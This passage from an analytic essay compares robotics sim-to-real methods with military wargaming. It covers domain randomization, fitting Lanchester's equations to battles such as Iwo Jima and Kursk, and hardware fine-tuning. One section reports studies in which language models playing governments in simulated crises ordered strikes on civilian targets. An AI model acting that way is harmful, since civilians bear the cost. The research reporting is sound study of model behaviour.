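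Each extra randomized parameter makes training harder, and Mehta and colleagues cite evidence that the experience required may grow exponentially with the number of parameters. Sampling all values equally often also wastes training on easy cases. In a simulated moon landing with engine strengths from 8 to 20, policies trained this way still failed with the weakest engines. Mehta's group therefore added a second learning program that proposes parameter values where the policy's behavior differs most from its behavior in the default simulator. Once the policy can handle those values, the program proposes others.

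Both methods were tested on a real robot arm that had to touch a target or push a puck. Each method supplied five policies per task, and each policy tried 25 random goals at every setting of motor torque or puck friction, for 125 trials per method at each setting. The selective method did as well or better, and its results varied less between trials. Because both methods randomize, the test compares ways of choosing simulators and doesn't measure what randomization adds.

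Randomizing over wide ranges can hurt performance, which is clearest when a robot has to be fast. In *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025) trained policies for a model car on a 17-metre track. They multiplied the simulator's parameters by random factors with a standard deviation of 0, 2, 5 or 10%, and tested each version over 20 laps. More variation in tyre grip made the car slower but kept it closer to the track. Varying all the car's parameters, including mass and weight distribution, made it slower than varying grip alone, and it also strayed further off the track.

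The policy had no memory, so it couldn't estimate the tyres' grip from the last few moments of driving. It had to drive in a way that worked on every surface it had trained on, which is too slow for a surface with good grip. Czechmanowski and colleagues settled on varying only the grip, by 2%. With this setting, the real car averaged 5.77 seconds a lap, compared with 5.94 for a driver who had come fifth in the Polish indoor championship. A policy whose simulator left out the lag in the steering and motor averaged 6.79 seconds. Czechmanowski and colleagues conclude that randomization can't fully make up for an inaccurate model.

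Ranges can also be too narrow. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a humanoid's forward speed was off by 0.35 metres per second after training with narrow ranges, 0.27 with wide ranges and 0.20 with ranges chosen as a compromise. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that overly broad ranges can make a policy cautious without fixing the failures engineers saw on the robot.

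### When randomization provably works

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, asked when a policy that has trained only on randomized simulators must do well on a real system it has never met. They measure how far it falls short of $\pi^*$, the best policy for the real system:

$$Gap(\pi) = J_{real}(\pi^*) - J_{real}(\pi).$$

Their main result depends on four conditions:

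- One simulator in the set matches the real system exactly.
- From any state, a suitable policy can reach any other within $D$ steps on average, so no mistake is final.
- The policy has a memory of the run so far.
- Training finds the policy with the best average over the set, counting every simulator equally.

With $M$ simulators and runs of $H$ steps, the gap is then at most a constant times

$$D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}.$$

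Apart from the slowly growing logarithm, this limit doubles when the run becomes four times as long, so the limit on loss per step halves. If every two simulators differ clearly somewhere, the limit grows more slowly, with the cube of the logarithm of $H$. Without that condition, no policy can guarantee that the loss grows more slowly than $\sqrt{H}$ on every such set of simulators.

The proof first supposes that some policy falls short of the best by at most $C$ in each of the $M$ simulators. Domain randomization picks the policy with the highest average value, so its average shortfall is also at most $C$. Shortfalls can't be negative, so its shortfall in any one simulator, including the one that matches reality, is at most $MC$. With ten simulators and a $C$ of 2 points, that limit is 20 points. The rest of the proof constructs a policy with a small $C$. When the simulators differ clearly,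 this policy first tries actions whose results tell them apart, then plays the best policy for the one that fits those results.

Friction can take infinitely many values, so $M$ does not apply. Chen and colleagues replace it with one divided by the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real system, and add a small term for the remaining difference. If one draw in 100 comes close, the limit is about $100C$. This agrees with the practical warning in *Physical AI* that a range containing the true value is of little use if almost no draws fall near it. The extension also requires the policy's results to change smoothly around the real system. If that condition fails, or if some mistakes are final, the gap can grow in proportion to $H$, so the policy may lose a fixed share of its reward however long it runs.

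The theorem describes an idealized case even for robots. According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), all known results of this kind assume at least that the number of possible actions is finite, but a motor command can usually take any value in a range.

War violates the theorem's conditions more seriously. A government that has surrendered can't recover its starting position by making better moves later, and a fleet sent out to learn how good the enemy's missiles are may not return. No wargame variant exactly matches the coming war, either. The theorem therefore offers little assurance about a plan for one decisive campaign. An adviser that revises its recommendations over a long crisis does at least meet the memory condition, unlike a plan fixed on the first day.

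### The same idea in policy analysis

Policy analysts developed a similar method called exploratory modelling. In *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), Steven Bankes of RAND contrasted it with consolidative modelling, in which analysts put what they know into one model and use it as a substitute for the real system. When they know too little for that, they can run many versions of a model, each with different guesses about the unknowns, and look for conclusions that hold across them.

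Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Bankes built a decision method on this, robust decision making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts start with a few candidate strategies and test each one in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They often score a strategy by its regret, which is how much it gives up compared with the best candidate for the same future. For strategy $a$ in future $v$, that is

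$$R(a, v) = \max_{a'} J(a', v) - J(a, v).$$

The analysts then search the results for a simple description of the futures in which a promising strategy fails, such as "resupply takes more than ten days and the ally closes its ports". Planners revise the strategy for these cases, and the analysts test it again. Nobody has to agree on how probable each future is. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert et al., 2016) applied the method to the mix of munitions that the American military should buy.

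Combat modellers have a closer parallel in data farming, which Alfred Brandstein and Gary Horne developed for the U.S. Marine Corps in the late 1990s. They ran simple combat simulations many thousands of times with different settings and looked for surprises, such as a point at which slightly slower communications turn a victory into a defeat. Trying every combination of settings soon becomes impractical, since ten parameters with five values each give almost ten million, so data farmers often use a Latin hypercube. For 100 runs, they divide each parameter's range into 100 slices, use every slice once and shuffle the order separately for each parameter. This covers each range evenly but leaves out most combinations.

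These methods usually test strategies that people wrote, whereas domain randomization changes the policy after every batch of runs. The difference shrinks if planners keep revising a strategy until it passes, because the strategy may then fit the particular futures in the test. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends checking a robot's policy on parameter settings that its training didn't use, and a staff could hold back some wargame variants to test a strategy the same way.

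Domain randomization can also vary conditions other than physical quantities. Researchers have started to use it to train language-model agents, which a staff might use as advisers. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) trained tool-using agents on examples with garbled text, failing services and irrelevant tools.

### What a staff would vary

A wargame offers at least four things to vary.

| What changes | Example | Plan that would lose its advantage |
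|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Red's missiles reach 300, 450 or 600 km | One that keeps ships just outside an assumed 300 km |
| Terrain and weather | Mud halves road speeds, or a bridge is down | One that needs two columns to arrive together |
| Opponent's doctrine | Red attacks early, waits or gives up ground | One that counts on a single Red script |
| Umpires | Three umpires judge the same moves separately | One that relies on a single umpire's beliefs |

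The Army's training in OpSim varied little of this.

Capabilities and weather are easy to vary in a combat simulation because a programmer only has to change some numbers. A new doctrine requires someone to write or train a new opponent. Umpires are the hardest to vary, since running four versions of a two-week exercise like GE 26 would take the Air Force eight weeks. A staff under time pressure will therefore probably vary the hardware but not the assumptions about people, although errors in those assumptions may well be larger. Language models could supply many umpires with little effort, but models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes about how governments behave.

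The randomized values have to make sense together. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* warns that implausible combinations teach a robot the wrong lessons. If a program draws Red's missiles and radars independently, many variants will give Red long-range missiles and no way to find targets for them. A plan could do well on average by beating this harmless enemy.

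Drawing an opponent's plan at random also assumes that the opponent won't adapt to the strategy it faces. In the earlier two-route example, suppose Red guards the south in four variants out of five. Attacking in the north then averages $0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 78\%$ and looks robust, although Red can still respond by moving north. Varying doctrine protects only against uncertainty about what Red has planned, not against Red changing its plan in response.

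### Three plans in four variants

How the staff combines the results can matter as much as what it varies in the game. Suppose it plays three plans in four variants of a wargame. The first variant is the version it usually plays.

| | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 | Variant 4 | Average | Worst | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 95 | 40 | 35 | 30 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Plan B | 70 | 65 | 60 | 55 | 62.5 | 55 | 25 |
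| Plan C | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 35 |

A staff that plays only its usual game picks A, which beats B by 25 points. B has the highest average over the four variants. A staff that wants the best worst case picks C, which never scores below 60. A staff that uses minimax regret picks the plan whose largest shortfall from the best plan in any variant is smallest, which is B. C is ruled out because it scores 35 points less than A in the first variant.

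Domain randomization normally uses the average result across variants. That is reasonable for a robot that will make thousands of trips, because good and bad trips balance out. A government that fights one war may care more about the worst case, but choosing by the worst case ignores everything C gives up when conditions are good.

Plan A's scores look like those of a plan that exploits the usual game, but they don't prove that it does. The first variant might be the accurate one, in which case the staff has rejected a real discovery. Plan B would then score 25 points less than A, and C would score 35 less, much as the model car lost time on a grippy track.

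### An error that every variant shares

Suppose that all four variants credit B with 20 points too many, perhaps because they all run on the same program, which ignores the fuel that B's long advance would burn. B is really worth 50, 45, 40 and 35, an average of 42.5, the lowest of the three plans. The staff still sees an average of 62.5, and playing 4,000 more variants on the same program would only make it more confident in B. With the correct values, both the average and the worst case favour C, and minimax regret favours A.

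A plan's average score over $n$ variants has three parts:

$$\bar{S} = V + c + \frac{1}{n}(d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_n).$$

Here $V$ is the plan's real value, $c$ is the error that all the variants share, and $d_i$ is the additional error in variant $i$. If the additional errors are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, their average over $n$ variants has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Adding more variants does not reduce the shared error $c$.

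In the earlier example with 1,000 plans, the wargame's error had a standard deviation of 10. Suppose this error consists of a part shared by all variants, with a standard deviation of 6, and a part that differs between variants, with a standard deviation of 8 ($6^2 + 8^2 = 10^2$). The plan with the highest average score then performs as follows.

| Variants per plan | Winner's score | Winner's real value | Overstatement |
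|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.2 | 57.2 | 29.0 |
| 10 | 76.6 | 59.9 | 16.7 |
| 100 | 75.4 | 60.3 | 15.1 |
| No limit | 75.3 | 60.4 | 14.9 |

Using ten wargame variants removes most of the overstatement that variants can remove, and also leads to a better plan. Using more than ten adds almost nothing. Domain randomization, as borrowed from robotics, therefore protects against errors that differ between variants but not against errors they share.

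Varying numbers inside one program mostly addresses parameter error. A structural error, such as the vortices missing from the robotic fish's simulator, usually remains in every version. A staff is more likely to expose such an error by playing the plan in games that different people built on different assumptions, such as a combat simulation, a board game and a discussion with an umpire. If the fourth variant came from a program that does count fuel, B would score 35 there and average 57.5, less than C's 60. Minimax regret would still pick B, but the drop in B's score would give the staff a reason to check what the other three variants left out.

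### Who sets the ranges

Engineers usually calibrate a simulator against the real robot first, then randomize its parameters around the measured values. They still choose the ranges partly by guesswork. Carvalho and Nolfi (2022), in *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics*, write that the field lacks methods for choosing suitable ranges. According to Mehta and colleagues, engineers whose policy fails on the robot typically adjust the ranges by trial and error. In their own simulated moon landing, Mehta and colleagues first let the engine strength go as low as 6 and got useless policies. They then inspected the simulation and found that the task is almost impossible below about 8.

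A defence staff doesn't get that kind of feedback. Past wars may narrow the range for an advance rate or a loss rate, but no measurement narrows the range for how long Red's government would keep fighting. Someone has to choose that range, and that person may have a stake in the result. Suppose an officer who favours plan A adds three variants that differ only slightly from the first. Each is defensible by itself, but A now averages 69.3 and B 65.7, so A ranks first on the average. Near copies don't affect the worst case, but a single harsh variant can. If C scored 50 in a fifth variant and B scored 55, B would rank first on the worst case.

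OpenAI's automatic widening doesn't solve this problem, because it expands the range for as long as the policy performs well, whether or not the added values are likely in the real world. The procedure could still be useful for advice. A staff could speed up Red's resupply in steps until plan B fails, then report the speed at which it failed. Logistics officers can then judge whether Red could really resupply that fast, without having agreed on a range beforehand.

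The same approach works for probabilities. Assuming variants 2 to 4 are equally likely, plan A has the highest average score only if variant 1 is more likely than the other three together. A commander can argue with that statement more easily than with a score of 62.5. It also helps if people who didn't write the plans choose the variants before anyone has seen the scores.

None of this helps with a possibility nobody thinks of. However widely an American staff had varied the number of Japanese aircraft and the accuracy of their bombs, no variant would have included kamikaze attacks until someone suggested that pilots might crash on purpose.

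## System identification and fitting combat models to history

Domain randomization requires someone to guess the ranges. Engineers can replace part of the guess with measurement, which is called system identification. If the real robot slides further than the simulated one after the same push, the simulated floor probably has too much friction, and lowering it brings the two closer together. Military analysts have attempted something similar since the 1950s by fitting combat equations to records of past battles.

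### Fitting a simulator to a recording

Engineers start by exciting the robot, which means sending it commands that make it move, and they record the commands together with the joint angles and speeds that follow. They then send the same commands to the simulated robot and change its parameters until its motion comes as close as possible to the recording. If $x_t$ is the recorded state at step $t$ and $\hat{x}_t(\xi)$ the simulated one with parameters $\xi$, the usual aim is to find the $\xi$ that minimizes

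$$\sum_t \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t(\xi) \rVert^2.$$

A program can try thousands of parameter values to find the one that best fits a recording. Careful engineers then test that value on a recording that wasn't used in the fit.

System identification corrects parameter errors, but it can hide structural ones. If a motor delivers 10 newton-metres on a full battery and 7 on a nearly empty one, and half the recording is made in each condition, the best-fitting constant torque is 8.5, which is wrong in both.

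### Motions that reveal a parameter

Suppose engineers know neither the mass $m$ of a sled nor the friction force $f$ that holds it back. They push with 10 newtons, and the sled accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. Newton's second law then gives

$$10 - f = 2m.$$

A 3-kilogram sled with 4 newtons of friction satisfies this equation, as do a 5-kilogram sled with no friction and infinitely many combinations in between. A parameter is identifiable if the data are compatible with only one value of it, so neither the mass nor the friction is identifiable here. Repeating the same push a hundred times would average out measurement noise but would not resolve the ambiguity.

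A push of 20 newtons resolves the ambiguity, because the 3-kilogram sled accelerates at 5.3 metres per second squared and the frictionless one at 4. The ambiguity is harmless for a policy that only pushes with 10 newtons, since both simulators predict the same motion at that force. But training favours whichever policy scores best, and that policy may push with 20 newtons.

Engineers therefore choose motions for what they reveal about the robot. Moving an arm slowly shows its weight but gives little information about forces that grow with speed. Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025) automated this choice in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*. Their method simulates many candidate sets of parameters in parallel and keeps those that best predict the recorded motion. It then searches for walking commands with high Fisher information,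 a measure of how strongly the expected data depend on the parameters, and records the robot following them. They report that the resulting policies outperformed the alternatives they tested by 42 to 63% on various locomotion tasks.

### Refitting as the policy changes

A recording made before training covers the motions that engineers thought of, and the trained policy may move differently, as the robotic fish did when it switched to a rapid flutter. Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, dealt with this by alternating between training and measurement. Their method, SimOpt, works with a distribution of parameters, so the policy still trains on varied simulators:

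1. Train a policy on simulators drawn from the current distribution.
2. Run the policy three times on the real robot and record what happens.
3. Run it in 9,600 simulators drawn from the distribution, and measure how far each simulated run departs from the real ones.
4. Shift the distribution towards the parameters that gave the closest runs, and repeat steps 3 and 4 several times with the same recordings.
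5. Return to step 1 with the new distribution.

Each shift covers only a limited distance, because the policy may behave senselessly in simulators very unlike those it trained on.

In one task, a robot had to swing a peg, hung from its hand on a soft rope, into a hole tilted at 45 degrees. It missed at first, but after two rounds of fitting, which used only six real runs in total, it succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. In the other task, a different robot had to open a drawer. At first it pushed so hard on the handle that its fingers opened, but after one round it succeeded in all 20 trials. The method needed only the joint angles and the position of the peg or handle, so nobody had to measure the rope's stiffness.

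The fitted values may not be the true ones. Chebotar and colleagues found that joint compliance (how far a joint gives way under load) and damping had partly opposite effects, so overestimating one could offset overestimating the other. The sled had the same problem. SimOpt can tolerate this because it takes new measurements whenever the policy changes, which may reveal that a combination of values works only for the old motions.

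BayRn, a method that Muratore, Eilers and colleagues (2020), in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*, tested on real robots, makes no attempt to match the motion. It uses only the score that a policy earns on the hardware. If $\phi$ describes the distribution of simulators and $\theta^*(\phi)$ is the policy that results from training on it, BayRn looks for

$$\max_{\phi} J_{real}(\theta^*(\phi)).$$

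BayRn starts with five randomly chosen distributions, trains a policy on each and runs every policy five times on the robot. A statistical model then picks the next distribution to try, balancing high expected scores against the need to explore less-tested distributions. BayRn repeats this at most fifteen more times, for a total of up to about 100 real runs.

Scores alone were enough for a robot arm that had to swing a ball on a string into a cup. The operator entered 1 if the ball landed in the cup, 0.5 if it hit the rim and 0 otherwise. SimOpt couldn't be used there because the arm recorded no observations. Another machine had to swing a pendulum upright and balance it. Policies trained without randomization failed at this, while the typical policy trained with BayRn, SimOpt or ordinary randomization succeeded. Results varied much more with ordinary randomization than with the other two.

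On the pendulum, SimOpt sometimes fitted extreme parameter values, which made the next policy useless. That policy then produced poor recordings, which made the next fit worse. Muratore and colleagues also warn that a policy that barely excites the system provides too little information for the fit.

BayRn's indirect approach can still recover physical values. In a test with a simulator standing in for the real system, it came within about 1% and 4% of the two true masses. But the method doesn't require accurate values, and it would select a wrong mass if that mass compensated for a mechanism missing from the simulator and gave better policies.

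Both methods try the current policy on the real system between three and a hundred times and use the results to change the simulator. No military staff can do that with a war plan. Analysts are left with the older form of system identification, fitting a model to recorded data, in this case from battles that other people fought for other reasons.

### Lanchester's equations

The best-known combat equations come from Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who published them in 1916 in *Aircraft in Warfare*. Let $B$ and $R$ be the numbers of Blue and Red soldiers still fighting. The square law assumes that every soldier can aim at any enemy, so each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting:

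$$\frac{dB}{dt} = -aR, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = -bB.$$

Here $a$ is the number of Blue soldiers that one Red soldier puts out of action per day, and $b$ is the reverse. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives

$$b(B_0^2 - B^2) = a(R_0^2 - R^2),$$

where $B_0$ and $R_0$ are the starting numbers. Strength grows with the square of numbers, so an army twice as large can beat one whose soldiers are individually almost four times as effective.

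The linear law describes a series of duels, or fire into an area where the enemy is hiding. Losses then depend on both numbers:

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = -aBR, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = -bBR.$$

The same division now gives $B_0 - B = (a/b)(R_0 - R)$. Blue loses a fixed number of soldiers for each Red soldier it puts out of action, whether it attacks with a hundred soldiers or a hundred thousand.

A third version, the logarithmic law, makes a side's losses depend only on its own number, which suits armies that lose more people to disease than to the enemy. All of these are special cases of

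$$\frac{dB}{dt} = -aR^pB^q, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = -bB^pR^q,$$

so fitting a combat law to a battle means choosing $a$, $b$, $p$ and $q$. In the terms used for robots, $a$ and $b$ are parameters, while the exponents stand for the structure. Lanchester treated $a$ and $b$ as constant throughout a battle.

### Iwo Jima, the Ardennes and Kursk

*A Verification of Lanchester's Law* (Engel, 1954) was the first well-known test of the law, and it used data from the American capture of Iwo Jima in February and March 1945. About 54,000 Americans faced 21,500 Japanese, and another 19,000 Americans arrived within the first week. Engel had daily casualty figures for the Americans. For the Japanese, he knew only how many there were at the start and that practically none were left at the end.

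He therefore divided the total Japanese losses by the sum of the daily American troop numbers, which gave $b = 0.0106$. He used this value to reconstruct the Japanese strength for each day, and a similar division gave $a = 0.0544$. He drew the resulting curve of American strength over the real one and judged by eye that they agreed.

In *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima*, Stymfal (2022) repeated Engel's analysis by simulating more than three billion battles on a computer. He scored each fit by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the data that the fit accounts for.

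| Law | $p$ | $q$ | $R^2$ for American strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | 0 | 0.994 |
| Linear | 1 | 1 | 0.903 |
| Logarithmic | 0 | 1 | 0.941 |
| Best exponents found | 1.05 | 0 | 0.995 |

The square law fits the data well here, but so do many other laws. Stymfal found that a wide range of exponents gave an $R^2$ above 0.99, and he points out that the missing Japanese figures leave the equations loosely constrained. Each law implies a different curve for Japanese strength, and there is no daily record to test those curves against.

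The scores are also less impressive than they look. Stymfal's program calculates $R^2$ as the squared correlation between the real and the fitted American strength, so a curve isn't penalized for being too low every day. The fits also take the arrival of reinforcements as given, and reinforcements account for the biggest jumps in the data. By this measure, even a rule that the Americans lose 580 soldiers every day, whatever the size of either force, scores about 0.91, slightly better than the linear law.

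The landing schedule doesn't seem to matter much to the fit either. Samz (1972), in *Some Comments on Engel's “A Verification of Lanchester's Law”*, used revised figures with a different schedule, and these also fitted Lanchester's equations closely.

The choice of law greatly changes what a planner would learn from the battle. Under the square law, Stymfal's best fit makes each Japanese defender about five times as effective as each American. Under the linear law, the two coefficients are almost equal. To defeat the garrison without reinforcements, the Americans would have needed about 48,000 troops under the square law and about 22,000 under the linear law. The linear law fits this battle less well, so a planner would have some reason to believe the larger figure, but evidence from other battles favors different laws.

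Bracken (1995), in *Lanchester models of the ardennes campaign*, used daily data for both sides of the German offensive of December 1944 and the Allied counterattack. He combined soldiers, tanks, armoured carriers and artillery into one measure of strength, and the linear law fitted in all four versions of his model. He estimated that the Allies were individually more effective when he counted only combat troops, but that the two sides were equal when he included support troops.

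Three years later, Fricker (1998), in *Attrition models of the Ardennes campaign*, estimated the parameters more accurately, used the entire campaign and added air sorties. He concluded that neither the linear nor the square law fits. According to Stymfal, Fricker's best equation has $p = 0$, so a side's losses depend on its own size and not on the enemy's. Hartley and Helmbold (1995), in *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models*, found that data from the Inchon-Seoul campaign of the Korean War do not fit a square law with constant coefficients.

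*Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) helped to explain the disagreement. For both battles, many different combinations of exponents fitted about equally well, so small changes in the data or the fitting method could greatly change which combination fitted best. None of the standard laws fitted particularly well or consistently better than the others. When Lucas and Dinges (2004) counted only the units actually fighting at Kursk, the linear law had an $R^2$ of 0.62, the logarithmic law 0.54 and the square law 0.29.

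Modern combat simulations are more detailed than Lanchester's equations and include terrain, sensors and individual weapons. Each detail adds parameters, but the historical battles available for estimating them are the same, with the same gaps in their records. It is already hard to estimate four parameters from Kursk, and estimating four hundred would be no easier. Analysts can measure some of these parameters separately, for instance on a firing range, though soldiers on a range aren't under fire.

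### One record, two plans

Lucas and Turkes conclude that an analyst can use any of the basic laws, because with the right coefficients they all give about the same result. This is true when the analyst is reproducing a past battle, but not when using the law to choose a different plan.

Suppose the only record is of a battle in which Blue started with 1,000 soldiers and had 600 left after destroying all 800 of Red's. The square law with equal effectiveness fits exactly, since

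$$1000^2 - 600^2 = 640{,}000 = 800^2.$$

The linear law also fits exactly, with a loss ratio of $a/b = 0.5$, because Blue lost 400 soldiers and Red 800.

A planner now proposes to cut Red's force in two and fight the halves one after the other, each 400 strong. According to the square law, Blue has

$$\sqrt{1000^2 - 400^2 - 400^2} \approx 825$$

soldiers left. According to the linear law it loses 200 in each fight and again ends with 600. Dividing Red is unlikely to be free, so suppose it costs Blue 100 soldiers before the main fighting begins.

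| Plan | Blue survivors, square law | Blue survivors, linear law |
|---|---|---|
| Fight all of Red at once | 600 | 600 |
| Fight the halves separately | 825 | 600 |
| Fight the halves separately, after losing 100 to divide them | 700 | 500 |

With that loss included, dividing Red is the better choice under the square law but the worse one under the linear law. The wrong choice means 100 fewer survivors in either case, so a commander who cares only about the average number of survivors should divide Red if the square law is more likely than not. Both laws fit the only recorded battle exactly, so the record can't settle whether it is.

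Searching for plans can make such an ambiguity worse. An optimizer that uses the square law will favor plans that break Red into ever smaller pieces, because the law predicts the largest gains from them. These plans also differ most from the battle that supported the law.

Daily figures from both sides would help, because when Red is down to 400, Blue has lost 279 soldiers under the square law and 200 under the linear law. So would a battle with different starting numbers, which is the counterpart of pushing the sled with 20 newtons. But nobody arranges battles to identify parameters. Generals tend to attack where they are stronger, with their better troops, in weather that suits them, so numbers, quality and circumstances change together, and their effects are hard to separate using the historical record.

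Fitting to history can still rule out bad combat models, such as one that would have had the Americans lose at Iwo Jima. A staff could also follow SimOpt in keeping a whole distribution rather than a single fit. It would retain every law that fits the record about equally well and test a plan under each. For the plan to divide Red, the staff would then report 700 or 500 survivors, depending on the law, against 600. Reporting both results is less convenient than reporting one number, but it better describes what the staff knows.

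### Two forecasts that failed in opposite directions

Predicting a war is a harder test of a combat model than fitting the model to a past war. Before the ground offensive against Iraq in February 1991, forecasts commonly put American casualties in the thousands, and some put them in the tens of thousands. In the war, 148 Americans died in combat and 467 were wounded. Stephen Biddle's *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) puts the whole coalition's dead at 240 out of 795,000 troops, which is fewer than one in 3,000 and less than a tenth of Israel's rate in the Six-Day War of 1967.

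Biddle attributes this to an interaction between Iraqi mistakes and the coalition's new technology. Iraqi units made serious mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly, and the new technology made those mistakes far deadlier than older weapons would have. He supports this with simulations of one tank battle, 73 Easting, in which American losses rose when he removed either the Iraqi mistakes or the American technology. The evidence comes partly from a simulator, so it is weaker than a field test would be. If he is right, earlier wars could not have revealed the effect, because none had combined such mistakes with such weapons.

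In early February 2022, Fox News reported that General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, had told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full Russian invasion. Russia invaded that month, failed to take the city and withdrew from the surrounding region by early April. Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien argue in *The Russia-Ukraine War: A Study in Analytic Failure* (2024) that leading analysts overrated the Russian armed forces and underrated the Ukrainian ones.

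These forecasts of 2022 were largely expert judgement, and nobody has traced them to a fitted equation, so they test the beliefs that go into wargames more than they test any combat law. Forecasters overestimated the defender in 1991 and the attacker in 2022. An analyst who had corrected a model after the Gulf War by making well-equipped attackers more effective would have been further off about Kyiv.

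### Simulated people

Combat laws leave out decisions, which make up most of a strategic wargame. If language models play the governments and commanders, they become part of the simulator, and their behavior needs to be checked against that of real people.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) was an early check. In it, 107 national security experts in 21 teams played a fictional crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, each team set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the weapon had misfired and killed or injured Chinese crews, and the team had to plan a response. The two moves had 21 possible actions in total. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, now several generations old, then played simulated teams in the same game, 80 times for each set-up.

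GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for only 8. Even for those actions, a model could differ quite a lot from the experts without the test detecting it, because the margin of error is about 21 percentage points either way when half of 21 teams choose an action.

Advice depends on what would happen if Blue acted differently, so a better test for advice is whether simulated people react to changes as real people do. Lamparth and colleagues varied three things between games. The two models and the experts responded to whether China sought to escalate, but not to how well the crew had trained. The weapon's accuracy affected both models significantly. The experts tended in the same direction, but there were too few teams to confirm the effect.

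The models did much worse at representing particular people. Describing every player on a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to what the team did. The simulated players also rarely disagreed, even when instructed to. When asked for a longer discussion before deciding, the teams became more aggressive, which brought them closer to the experts, but they also chose more actions, which took them further away. A staff that trained a plan against such opponents would therefore be tuning it partly to how long the simulated players talked.

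Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, compared three later models in 90 simulated crises. Gemini-2.5 ordered an average of 0.9 strikes on civilian targets per crisis, and LLaMA-3.1 ordered 3.47. No people played these crises, so the figures can't show which model is more realistic. But the gap is so large that at most one of the two can be a good stand-in for the same commander. A staff that picks a model without human data is making an arbitrary choice about how its simulated enemy behaves.

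Outside wargaming, researchers have much more human data, and the results are mixed. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) applied system identification to people in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They further trained a language model on more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, the resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of participants left out of its training data better than existing psychological models did.

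In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the behaviour of specific people, which is closer to what a wargame needs. They gave a language model each participant's answers to a long earlier survey and had it predict what that participant would do in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between people and their simulated twins averaged only about 0.2. The twins also varied less than the people did, which would make them easier than real opponents for a training algorithm to exploit.

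Those participants had answered hundreds of questions and could answer more. A head of government deciding whether to break a blockade is one person, perhaps facing that choice for the first time, and is unlikely to agree to be surveyed.

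## Hardware fine-tuning and what can replace it in strategy

Fitting a simulator to measurements reduces its errors but doesn't eliminate them. Roboticists deal with the rest through real-world fine-tuning, where the robot learns from its own runs. A military staff can't fight wars just to correct its advice, so it has to rely on weaker evidence from outside the wargame.

### Learning from the real robot

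The most direct method is to keep training on the hardware. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala et al., 2026) reports more than 100 such training runs on three machines: an arm that lifts a cube, a four-legged robot and a model race car that has to park. After training in simulation, the arm could find the real cube but often failed to grasp it. About ten minutes of further training, including resets, brought its success rate close to 100%. The car had been overshooting its parking spot and learned to stop faster and more precisely. The four-legged robot also improved, but its gain is weaker evidence about the reality gap because the researchers had deliberately limited the range of speeds it practised in simulation.

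Ordinary fine-tuning can make a policy worse. The algorithm that As and colleagues used has a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow each action. On the real robot, the critic overestimates the reward for some actions. The policy shifts towards those actions, which lead to states where the estimates are even less reliable. This is the optimizer's curse again, caused by the critic's errors instead of the simulator's.

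The remedy is to update the critic several times before each change to the policy, so that the critic's error shrinks first. If each update leaves a fraction $q$ of the error, then $M$ updates leave $q^M$. With $q = 0.9$, 90% of the error remains after one update and 12% after twenty. In experiments on three robots, As and colleagues updated the critic twenty times for every change to the policy and made each policy change smaller. When they updated both networks at the same rate, training improved none of the robots.

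Training in simulation still contributes much of a policy's success after fine-tuning on hardware. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) tested this with a robot arm that moves a chess king. After fine-tuning on 128 recordings of a person steering the real arm, about 15 minutes of motion in total, a policy previously trained in simulation succeeded in 18 of 25 trials, compared with only 2 of 25 for a policy without the simulation training.

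Engineers can also learn a correction instead of retraining the whole policy. If $f_{sim}$ is the simulator's prediction of the next state, they can fit a function $g$ to the differences between predictions and recordings, and train in the corrected simulator

$$x_{t+1} = f_{sim}(x_t, a_t) + g(x_t, a_t).$$

The correction can also go into the policy. In *HuGo* (2026), a language model writes a humanoid robot's policy as program code. One policy succeeded in 90% of simulated trials and 20% of real ones. The language model found from the real runs that the robot walked to a button correctly but its hand stopped short. Four rounds of refinement raised the real success rate to match the simulated one. The hand didn't stop short in simulation, so more refinement there would not have fixed the problem. The researchers chose to refine the policy that transferred worst, so the gain is probably larger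 than usual.

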